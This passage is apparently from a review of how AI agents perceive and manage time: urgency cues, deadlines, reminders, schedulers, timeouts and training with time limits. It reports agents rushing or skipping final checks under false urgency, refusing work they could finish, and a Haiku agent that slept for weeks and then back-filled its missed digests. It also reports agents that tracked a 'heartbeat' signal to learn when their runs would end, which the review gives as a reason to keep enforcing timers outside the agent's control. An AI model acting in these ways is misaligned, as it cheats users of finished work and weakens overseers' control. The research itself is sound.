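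The second experiment tested whether models save time when a user is in a hurry. Six models answered 2,017 questions with and without a sentence such as "Every second counts right now!!!" The added sentence shortened answers by an average of 11 percent on common-sense questions, 8 percent on school mathematics and 6 percent on hard science questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the first two sets. On the science questions, it rose for all six models, by up to about 4 percentage points.

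These savings are too small to help someone in a real hurry. QwQ-32B cut its average science answer from 6,847 tokens to 6,332. At 0.02 seconds per token, the user would wait 127 seconds instead of 137. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that "quick" and "brief" have similar meanings in the training data, so a model could shorten its answer because of that association, without connecting tokens to time.

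In the third experiment, BombRush, a model had to find a bomb on an 8-by-8 grid within 300 simulated seconds. Every token it generated used up some of that time, and each step began with a statement of the time left. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per step as the time ran down, while Qwen2.5-72B, which was brief from the start, barely changed. In a harder version, where the bomb moved, between 10 and 30 percent of runs ran out of time.

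All four models in BombRush wrote more per step, on average, than in an untimed treasure hunt on the same kind of grid. Their reasoning often mentioned the time pressure, but less often that writing less would save time. Qwen2.5-72B never mentioned the latter. The models were given the time left at every step, so BombRush tests how they respond to a countdown, not whether they can keep track of time without one.

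Together with the negotiation results, this evidence supports a modest version of the proposal. Models associate more text with more time, and some can convert between the two if they are given their generation speed and told to do so. The conversion can't account for time spent waiting for a slow tool or an absent user.

### Hurrying without a reason

An agent can also respond to false urgency. In the negotiations, the urgency note warned of an approaching deadline from the early messages on, when there could still be minutes left. The note looked successful because the test counted agreements. On a task where extra checking improves the result, the same note could make an agent stop too soon.

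When Qwen3-8B negotiated without reasoning, the countdown did not produce more deals, but the average value of the last offer fell from 9,108 points to 6,457, below the 9,000 points the two sides would have got by walking away. This is only weak evidence of rushing, because offers varied so much between runs.

Agents may also give up on work they have time to finish because they expect it to take too long. In AgentTime, GPT-5.6 Sol usually overestimated how long tasks would take, so it might turn down a job it could finish before a deadline. This is an inference, since the agents in that test made their forecasts without a deadline.

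An agent may also rush needlessly because it treats a limit on text as a limit on time. Suppose it has used 180,000 tokens of a 200,000-token context. It has room for 20,000 more, which take under seven minutes to generate at 0.02 seconds each. But the user may not need the result until tomorrow, and the harness may be able to shorten the earlier text so the agent can continue. If the agent skips its final tests because "time is short", it has confused the two limits. It can make the opposite mistake early in a session, assuming it has plenty of time because the context is almost empty when the deadline is two minutes away.

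A model that underestimates its remaining context may cut work short even if it doesn't confuse context with time. The harness can count tokens exactly, so it should report the remaining tokens and the remaining time as separate, labeled figures. It should also state what happens when the context is full, because wrapping up makes sense if the session will end but not if the harness will make room.

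### Doing something at a set time

Some tasks have a start time instead of a deadline. If a user asks an assistant at noon for a reminder at 9 pm, the harness has to run the model again at 9 pm, because the model can't start itself. An assistant without a scheduler should tell the user that it can't send the reminder.

Even a running agent may fail to act at the right moment. Prospective memory is psychologists' term for the ability to carry out a plan when its time comes. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested this ability in eight models, using a simulated week with 80 steps and 81 scored tasks. The simulation is based on a board game that psychologists use with people. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity such as pouring coffee, and can carry out tasks from a menu that also contains decoys.

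Some tasks depend on an event and others on the time, such as "Send the library email at 11:50". The scenes don't give the time. The agent has to ask for the clock, and it also has to ask for email, parcel tracking and other hidden information. The main score is

F1 = 2 × correct actions ÷ (2 × correct actions + wrong actions + missed actions)

If three tasks are due and the agent does two of them and nothing else, it scores 4 ÷ 5, or 80 percent. Taking every available action at every step would lower the score, because most of those actions would be wrong.

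Liu and Gabriel compared several setups. In one, the agent kept a to-do list. In others, it received regular reminders to check for hidden information, either at its own request or automatically. In another, three helper agents suggested what to check and a coordinator decided what to do.

| Set-up | Average F1 | Clock-dependent tasks done on time | Wrong actions, all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
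| Single agent | 60.0% | 46.4% | 199 |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 45.3% | 134 |
| Nudges if the agent wants them | 65.1% | 54.7% | 178 |
| Nudge every 60 simulated minutes | 56.6% | 55.2% | 422 |
| Nudge every 30 simulated minutes | 57.8% | 60.4% | 489 |
| Three helpers and a coordinator | 45.2% | 60.4% | 273 |

Without help, the models did fewer than half of the clock-dependent tasks on time. Nudges every half hour raised the share to 60 percent but more than doubled the number of wrong actions. A to-do list reduced wrong actions but didn't improve timing, probably because listing a task for 11:50 doesn't help an agent that doesn't check the clock.

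The best individual scores were 79.1 percent for GPT-5.4 with optional nudges and 78.9 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex with no help. (The paper's abstract lists 65.1 percent as GPT-5.4's score, but the results tables show that this is the average for all eight models.) No set-up was best for every model. Optional nudges raised Qwen3-8B's score from 42 to 72 percent but slightly lowered three other models' scores.

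An agent can check the time and still miss a task. In one run, an earlier message had moved a one-off task to 11:00, when a routine dose of medicine was also due. Qwen3-32B checked the time, took the medicine and left the other task undone. Across all models, no set-up scored above 47 percent on tasks whose time or trigger had changed.

The nudges came at fixed intervals and did not identify what was due. A real harness can do better by storing each task with its time and giving the model that task when it is due, so the model doesn't have to keep checking the time. But if the user reschedules the task, the agent has to update the stored time too, or the timer will go off at the old time.

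### Noticing a deadline that nobody asked it to watch

People also mention commitments without asking for a reminder. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which a user discussing photography mentions an anniversary toast at 4:45 pm. Several messages later, while sorting camera files, the user asks the time. A good assistant should bring up the toast.

*TriggerBench* has 1,265 such tasks, of which 286 concern deadlines. The rest include objects left behind and temporary shortcuts in code. *TriggerBench* tested GPT-4.1 on the deadline tasks with and without an explicit request for a reminder, in short and long conversations. In the "busy" versions, the user's last message also asked for something else, such as a restaurant recommendation. The table shows how often the model gave the reminder.

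| Conversation | Deadline only mentioned | User asked for a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| About 2,500 tokens | 59% | 81% |
| About 2,500 tokens, busy | 35% | 51% |
| 40,000 tokens | 26% | 58% |
| 40,000 tokens, busy | 15% | 33% |

Forgetting doesn't explain most of these failures. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about commitments and other details in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens, it answered at least 98 percent of the questions correctly. But more text, rather than more elapsed time, reduced the share of cases in which it raised the matter unprompted from over 90 percent in the shortest conversations to under 40 percent in the longest.

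Newer models gave far more reminders, including many unnecessary ones. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting gave the right reminder in 98 percent of ordinary cases. But when the danger had already passed or no rule applied, it still gave the reminder 56 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so only 17 percent of the time, but it missed more than a third of the reminders users needed.

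Prompts shifted the models along this trade-off but did not remove it. On a sample of the tasks, an instruction to be "hyper-vigilant" raised GPT-4o's success in ordinary cases by 28 points and lowered its success in staying silent by 35. The deadline tasks have no cases where silence is correct, so an agent that mentioned every deadline in every reply would get full marks. A developer who uses these tasks should add such cases, for example one where the user has already left for the appointment.

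Whether an agent has a deadline available when it needs it also depends on where the deadline is stored. A search of past messages found the relevant deadline in 57 percent of ordinary cases and 15 percent of busy ones. It missed deadlines because the current question had little in common with the note containing the deadline, as when the question was about camera files and the note was about a toast. A memory system that kept a short list of important facts permanently in the prompt had the deadline available in 95 percent of ordinary cases and 90 percent of busy ones. Deadlines suit such a list because there are usually few of them and the agent can remove each one when it has passed.

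### Using things before they expire

Agents also face deadlines set by other software. A cloud service may issue a download link that works for 15 minutes, or a token (here, a digital pass) that grants access for an hour. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *ContractBench*, a different group from the one behind the token-time hypothesis, define the period in which such an item is valid as

time of issue ≤ time of use < time of issue + lifetime

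An item that expires, such as a temporary link, must still be valid when the agent uses it, not only when the agent decides to use it. Suppose an agent gets a 15-minute link at 2:00 pm and at 2:06 starts a ten-minute test that must finish before it uses the link. The link expires at 2:15, one minute before the test ends. The agent should run the test before requesting the link, or request a new link after the test.

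*ContractBench* contains 33 tasks of this kind, run on a simulated clock. Timing failures include using an expired item, making too many requests within a set period, calling a service during planned downtime and overwriting a record that has changed since the agent read it. An agent can also act too early, for example by retrying before the server's waiting period ends.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the 38 models tested in *ContractBench*, completing 77.8 percent of its runs. This figure doesn't measure timing alone, because 24 of the 33 tasks also required the agent to copy a long link or code exactly. Newer models did not always score higher. Successive versions of GPT-5 scored 23, 71, 49 and 75 percent. Among the Qwen 3.5 models, the score rose from zero at 4 billion parameters to 57 percent at 9 billion, which *ContractBench* attributes to better restraint partway through a task, not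 to greater skill in calling tools.

An agent can tell from an expiry time when something stops working, but a delivery date is weaker evidence because goods can arrive late. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents run a simulated vending machine over a long period, and their performance often deteriorates even though each job is simple. When an order is due, an agent running such a business should check the stock or the delivery record. It should count the goods as available to sell only after confirming that they have arrived.

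## Choosing between outside clocks, prompts and training

A developer whose agent handles time badly can try four remedies. Ordinary software can keep the time and enforce limits. The harness can write dates, ages or countdowns into the prompt. The developer can train the model to use that information. Or the harness can feed elapsed time into the model's internal calculations without writing it in the text. Which remedy works depends on whether the agent has no access to the time, compares times incorrectly, or gets the right answer but doesn't act on it.

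| Remedy | Can fix | Cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Outside software | Wrong comparisons, overruns, missed start times | Poor use of the time available |
| Time in the prompt | Missing information | A model that has the time and doesn't use it |
| Training | Poor use of time information | A missing or wrong clock |
| Separate channel | Missing information, in a form that text can't alter | A wrong clock, or decisions unlike those in training |

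### Leaving the comparison to code

Many decisions about time, such as whether a saved page is too old or a job can still finish before a deadline, require only one subtraction and one comparison. Code can do both exactly and give the model only the conclusion. In the tests by Su and colleagues, supplying the date reduced the number of answers that treated a past event as upcoming, but stating that the event had passed eliminated such answers.

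However, the code needs a date it can read, so the model or the user first has to turn a phrase like "after the Easter holidays" in a note into a date. The code also makes only the comparisons somebody programmed.

### Hard limits that leave time for an answer

A hard timeout stops an agent when its time is up, whatever the model is doing. If it stops the agent without warning, the user may get nothing. *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations* (2026) describes a better arrangement, in which each task has a hard limit of 300 seconds and a soft limit 45 seconds earlier. An agent that reaches the soft limit gets one last model call, without tools, to answer from the evidence it has.

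The reserve has to cover the final answer and any step the harness can't interrupt. If an uninterruptible tool call may run for a minute, a 45-second reserve is too short.

A harness can also help the agent pace itself before it reaches the time limit. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (Ren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that sets a time budget for each task and shows the elapsed and remaining time at every turn. The first 30 percent of the budget is for exploring, the next 30 for building and the next 30 for checking. In the last 10 percent, the harness instructs the model to keep its work as it is. The agent may run past a boundary by up to 5 percent of the budget to finish a step, or three minutes in a one-hour task.

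With GPT-5.3-Codex, this harness solved 84.5 percent of 445 trials on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. That score also reflects the harness's other features, so it doesn't measure the value of the time display. Errors, mostly timeouts, interrupted 39 trials.

A timeout can't make an agent work longer. An agent that stops after ten minutes of a requested hour never reaches it.

### Waking an agent at the right moment

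An agent that works for weeks is idle most of the time, so something has to start it again. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to do this on eight tasks, using recorded news, market prices and social media posts. In the first, the model chose how long to sleep. In the second, it wrote a small program that woke it when a particular event occurred. In the third, it managed a cron schedule, which is a list of times at which ordinary software starts a job.

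The schedule clearly worked better than sleeping on the two tasks that required a web browser, where sleeping agents sometimes skipped whole days. One Claude Haiku agent assigned a daily news digest worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day.

But on a forecasting task, the schedule did worse than sleeping. Agents on the schedule woke more often and kept pushing their forecasts towards a firm yes or no, which made many of them confidently wrong. On every task, results varied more between repeated runs of the same model and method than they did on average between models or between methods, so a builder should compare several runs of each.

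Scheduled checks are poorly suited to unpredictable events. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Process*, simulated an assistant writing a long document while emails with deadlines arrived. When it saw new emails only after finishing a piece of writing, it missed 53 percent of the deadlines. Checking at fixed intervals reduced this to 44 percent, and letting each email interrupt the writing reduced it to 31 percent. The document was about equally complete in all three cases.

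Schedulers also have rules that affect when, and whether, a task runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, tasks scheduled within a Claude Code session start only while the program is open and Claude is idle. To spread the load on its servers, Anthropic delays most recurring tasks by up to half the interval between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes. If Claude is busy through several scheduled runs, the task runs only once afterwards. Recurring tasks are deleted automatically after seven days.

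A scheduled task can start late, which is acceptable for checking on a long test but not for sending an order that must go out at exactly 9 am. The harness should therefore give the agent the actual time as well as the scheduled one.

### When the clocks change

On 8 March 2026, most of the United States moved its clocks forward from 2 am to 3 am, so a task set for 2:30 that morning had a start time that didn't exist. Anthropic's *Claude Desktop app unresponsive* (2026) reports that the app entered an endless loop when it tried to find such tasks. Anthropic temporarily disabled scheduled tasks in the app, then told users to install a new version or switch for a while to a time zone without daylight saving.

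The fault was in ordinary software, so even a model with perfect judgment about time couldn't have prevented it. Outside clocks are more reliable than a model's guesses, but they need their own tests.

A builder should decide in advance how to handle a task scheduled for the hour that clocks skip in spring, for example by running it at the next valid time. In autumn, 1:30 am comes twice, so a daily task set for that time may run twice. Storing the time in UTC avoids both problems for a one-off task, but it would make a daily task move by an hour on the user's clock.

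### Putting the time in the prompt

Prompts are the obvious thing to try first when the model lacks information, because they add only a few tokens and need no training. They can be enough, as the countdowns were in the negotiations, but urgency cues can also make an agent hurry needlessly.

Adding a timestamp to the prompt may achieve little by itself. In the ChronoState test, Siavoshian and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, choose actions that depended on elapsed time. Before training, it chose correctly in 37.4 percent of cases when the prompt included the elapsed time and 37.3 percent when it didn't. After training on prompts that included the time, it scored 98.9 percent. This model needed training to use the information, but a larger or newer one might not.

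### Why a token limit is not a time limit

Developers often control how long a model works by limiting its tokens. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, January 2026) explains that this stops working once an agent uses slow tools, because waiting takes time but no tokens, and the agent can't know in advance how long each wait will be.

Tool speed also affects which model to use. Suppose a small model needs 2 seconds to write each step and a large one needs 8. With instant tools, the small model can take 300 steps in ten minutes and the large one 75. If each tool call takes 50 seconds, they can take 11 and 10, so the small model's speed hardly matters.

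Ma and colleagues found this pattern when six sizes of Qwen3 played text adventure games. With no tool delay and a time limit of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest in one game, ahead of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. With tool delays of about 50 seconds, the largest model did best in all four games.

### Rewarding an answer that arrives in time

Ma and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to work within a time limit, using a timer tool that reports the elapsed seconds. It first learned from a million worked examples by a larger model that had the timer. Reinforcement learning followed, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The reward was

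- 0 if the answer was late
- *a* if it was on time but wrong
- *a* + *r* + λ × sin(90° × time used ÷ time limit) if it was on time and correct

Here *a* is a fixed reward for finishing on time in the right format, *r* is the reward for being correct, and λ sets the size of a bonus for using the time available. An answer at half the limit gets 71 percent of the bonus, and one at nine-tenths gets 99 percent. The model therefore gains almost nothing by using the last tenth of its time, and it risks losing the whole reward by finishing late.

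The researchers also scaled the generation times up or down to imitate slower and faster computers. A model that had only memorised its usual speed would then often be wrong, so the scaling should encourage the model to use the timer.

The main test allowed three-quarters of the time the questions took without a limit. The table shows how many answers arrived on time.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Hard competition maths (AIME) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Easier competition maths (MATH) |
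|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 36% | 48% |
| Worked examples | 47% | 48% | 56% |
| Worked examples, then a reward for correctness only | 33% | 46% | 48% |
| Worked examples, then the timed reward | 53% | 52% | 56% |

Most of the gain came from the worked examples. The percentages are consistent with sets of 30 and 50 questions. If so, the timed reward added only two on-time answers in each of the first two columns and none in the third. But training with a reward for correctness alone undid much of the gain from the examples, so the timed reward may matter most for keeping the skill during further training.

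The fully trained model also gave more answers that were both correct and on time. The share rose from 27 to 33 percent on AIME, from 20 to 36 percent on GPQA and from 42 to 52 percent on MATH. Between 44 and 48 percent of its answers were still late.

The model improved much more on games and machine-learning tasks, but those results are weaker evidence about how it handles time, because it may simply have become better at the tasks. All four test games were among the games used in training, and the worked examples included half a million from data science.

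The bonus can make users wait longer than necessary. A correct answer after a tenth of the allotted time earns only 16 percent of the bonus, so training favours a slower answer even when a quick one is just as good. The bonus suits open-ended work better than simple questions.

### Rewarding a short answer when time is short

In May 2026, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on hard maths problems with a simpler reward, which was 1 for a correct answer within a token limit and 0 for anything else. Each problem came with a limit of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 or 8,000 tokens and a matching instruction. The instruction for 1,000 tokens began "Now time is urgent".

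For comparison, they trained two more copies, rewarding only correctness. These copies could write up to 8,000 or 16,000 tokens during training. The first two columns of results show the share of answers that were both correct and within the limit.

| Training | 1,000-token limit | 8,000-token limit | Correct at any length, 1,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23% | 41% |
| Correctness only, up to 16,000 tokens | 4% | 67% | 78% |
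| Correctness only, up to 8,000 tokens | 28% | 80% | 79% |
| Correct and within the limit | 73% | 78% | 77% |

The new reward made a large difference when the limit was tight, with little loss of accuracy. At the 2,000-token limit, however, the model got 69 percent of answers right regardless of length, compared with 77 percent for the copy trained on correctness with up to 8,000 tokens.

The model mostly learned to be brief. It used more tokens when the limit was higher, but stayed far below the loosest limit of 8,000. It averaged fewer than 500 tokens at the tightest limit and about 1,100 or 1,400 at the loosest, depending on which of the paper's two sets of figures is right.

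This experiment used token counts as a proxy for time, which is reasonable for one reply at a steady speed. But speed varies between installations, and the model in the experiment had no tools to wait for. The result shows that a model can learn to shorten its reasoning on request, but not that it can meet a deadline set in seconds.

A toy experiment in the same paper suggests why ordinary training produces slow reasoners. A simple program chose among five ways of thinking, from quick and rough to slow and accurate. When thinking took no time during training, the program learned to pick the slowest way in 94 percent of cases, and it missed 79 percent of its deadlines once thinking did take time. A program trained with thinking time included picked the slowest way in 21 percent of cases and missed no deadlines.

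Training can also teach a model to take silence into account, as it did with the small models trained on TicToc's human preferences. *TIME* (2026) describes conversations for training that include timestamps and "ticks", turns that contain only a time and represent a period when the user wrote nothing.

### Feeding in time outside the text

In ChronoState, published in August 2026, the elapsed time reaches the model without appearing among its tokens. The model is frozen, meaning that its original weights don't change, but the researchers train some small added parts. It works like this:

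1. An outside clock measures the seconds since some event, such as the moment a program saved a web page.
2. A formula turns that number into 31 others. Thirty are sines and cosines that repeat at 15 different speeds, like the hands of 15 clocks. The last is a logarithm, which keeps rising and so separates a minute from a week.
3. At 35 places inside the model, added components use the 31 numbers to calculate a scale γ and a shift β.
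4. They adjust the numbers *h* that the model is processing there: new *h* = *h* + α × (γ × *h* + β). The gate α starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as before. Training then opens the gate.
5. Further small adapters learn to turn the adjusted numbers into a choice of action.
6. The model picks one of four actions, such as reusing the saved page or fetching a new one.

The trained parts make up 0.3 percent of the whole system. Siavoshian and colleagues found that the model scored 93 percent on the standard test, 84 percent on new durations and 87 percent on new combinations of constraints. But it scored 51 percent on questions about usage quotas alone, which had appeared in training only alongside other constraints.

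Nobody can change the channel by writing in the prompt, which gives it an advantage over a timestamp. When the text gave a wrong time and the channel the right one, the model followed the channel in 91 percent of cases. It followed a wrong value in the channel almost as often, so the system needs a separate check on its clock.

On accuracy alone, simpler methods did as well or better. Training with the time in the prompt scored 98.9 percent. A basic statistical model given the same 31 numbers and a description of the situation scored 92 percent, and 71 percent on quotas. Ordinary code scored 100 percent because it used the same rules the researchers had used to write the correct answers.

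This is still far from a full agent. The model answered one multiple-choice question at a time, about a single elapsed time that the system had already chosen. A real agent might need to track how long ago a page was saved, a test started and the user left, and would have to act repeatedly as all three times changed. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which developers who use a commercial model through an API don't normally have.

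### Built in or computed outside?

Ma and colleagues argue that time awareness "should be an intrinsic capability" and criticise methods that depend on added machinery. Siavoshian and colleagues, who built such machinery, write that for many practical decisions "code is the right answer".

They disagree less about clocks than these statements suggest. Ma and colleagues trained a model that still reads its elapsed time from a timer tool, but they want the model itself to be able to plan with that reading.

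The choice depends mainly on whether a builder can list the necessary decisions in advance. For a booking assistant, most of them are known, such as whether an appointment has passed, an offer has expired or a reminder is due, and code can settle each one. An agent with an hour for a research task may have to decide whether to abandon a promising experiment, and simply comparing times won't settle that. In tests by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, GPT-6 Astra kept to a requested working time far better than Fable 5.1. Both could read a clock, so a better clock wouldn't have closed the gap.

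Code is easy to test and keeps working when the builder changes models. A trained skill may not extend to a new kind of decision, as the quota test shows, and a builder who fine-tunes one model has to repeat the work for the next. But a company that develops models can do the training once for all its customers, so for most builders "training" in practice means choosing a model that already has the skill.

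However an agent learns the time, the timer that enforces an important limit should run outside the agent, where the agent can't change it. One reason is an investigation, cited by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, of agents that used an outside "heartbeat" signal to find out when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs.

### The cheapest method for each job

The table assumes that the builder can change the harness. Only one row requires training a model.

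| Job | Cheapest method with evidence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Know today's date | The harness writes it in the prompt | A model that guesses may get the year right little more than half the time |
| Tell whether an event has passed | Code compares the dates and states the result | Wrong answers fell from 73 to 0 (Su and colleagues) |
| Decide whether saved information is too old | Code compares its age with a limit for that type of fact | FreshCache avoided 98% of new searches after a day, and 3.3% of what it reused came from changed pages |
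| Forecast how long work will take | Records of similar runs | Indirect: agents' own forecasts typically missed by a factor of 2.6 or more |
| Report how long work took | An elapsed-time tool | Estimates were almost exact (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko) |
| Work for a requested time | A model that already does this, with a clock | Typical miss of 1.18 times for Astra and 2.86 for Fable |
| Reach a decision before a deadline | A countdown with every message | One model's agreement rate rose from 4% to 32% |
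| Never exceed a limit | A hard timeout, with time reserved for a last answer | The timeout works whatever the model does, but the quality of the last answer needs testing |
| Shorten reasoning when time is short | Training that rewards correct answers within the limit | Success at 1,000 tokens was 73%, against 28% with a reward for correctness only (Li and colleagues) |
| Act at a set time | A scheduler, tested on days when the clocks change | It beat self-chosen sleep on both browser tasks (Jin and colleagues) |
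| React to an unpredictable event | Software that interrupts the agent | Missed email deadlines fell from 53% to 31% (Li and colleagues) |
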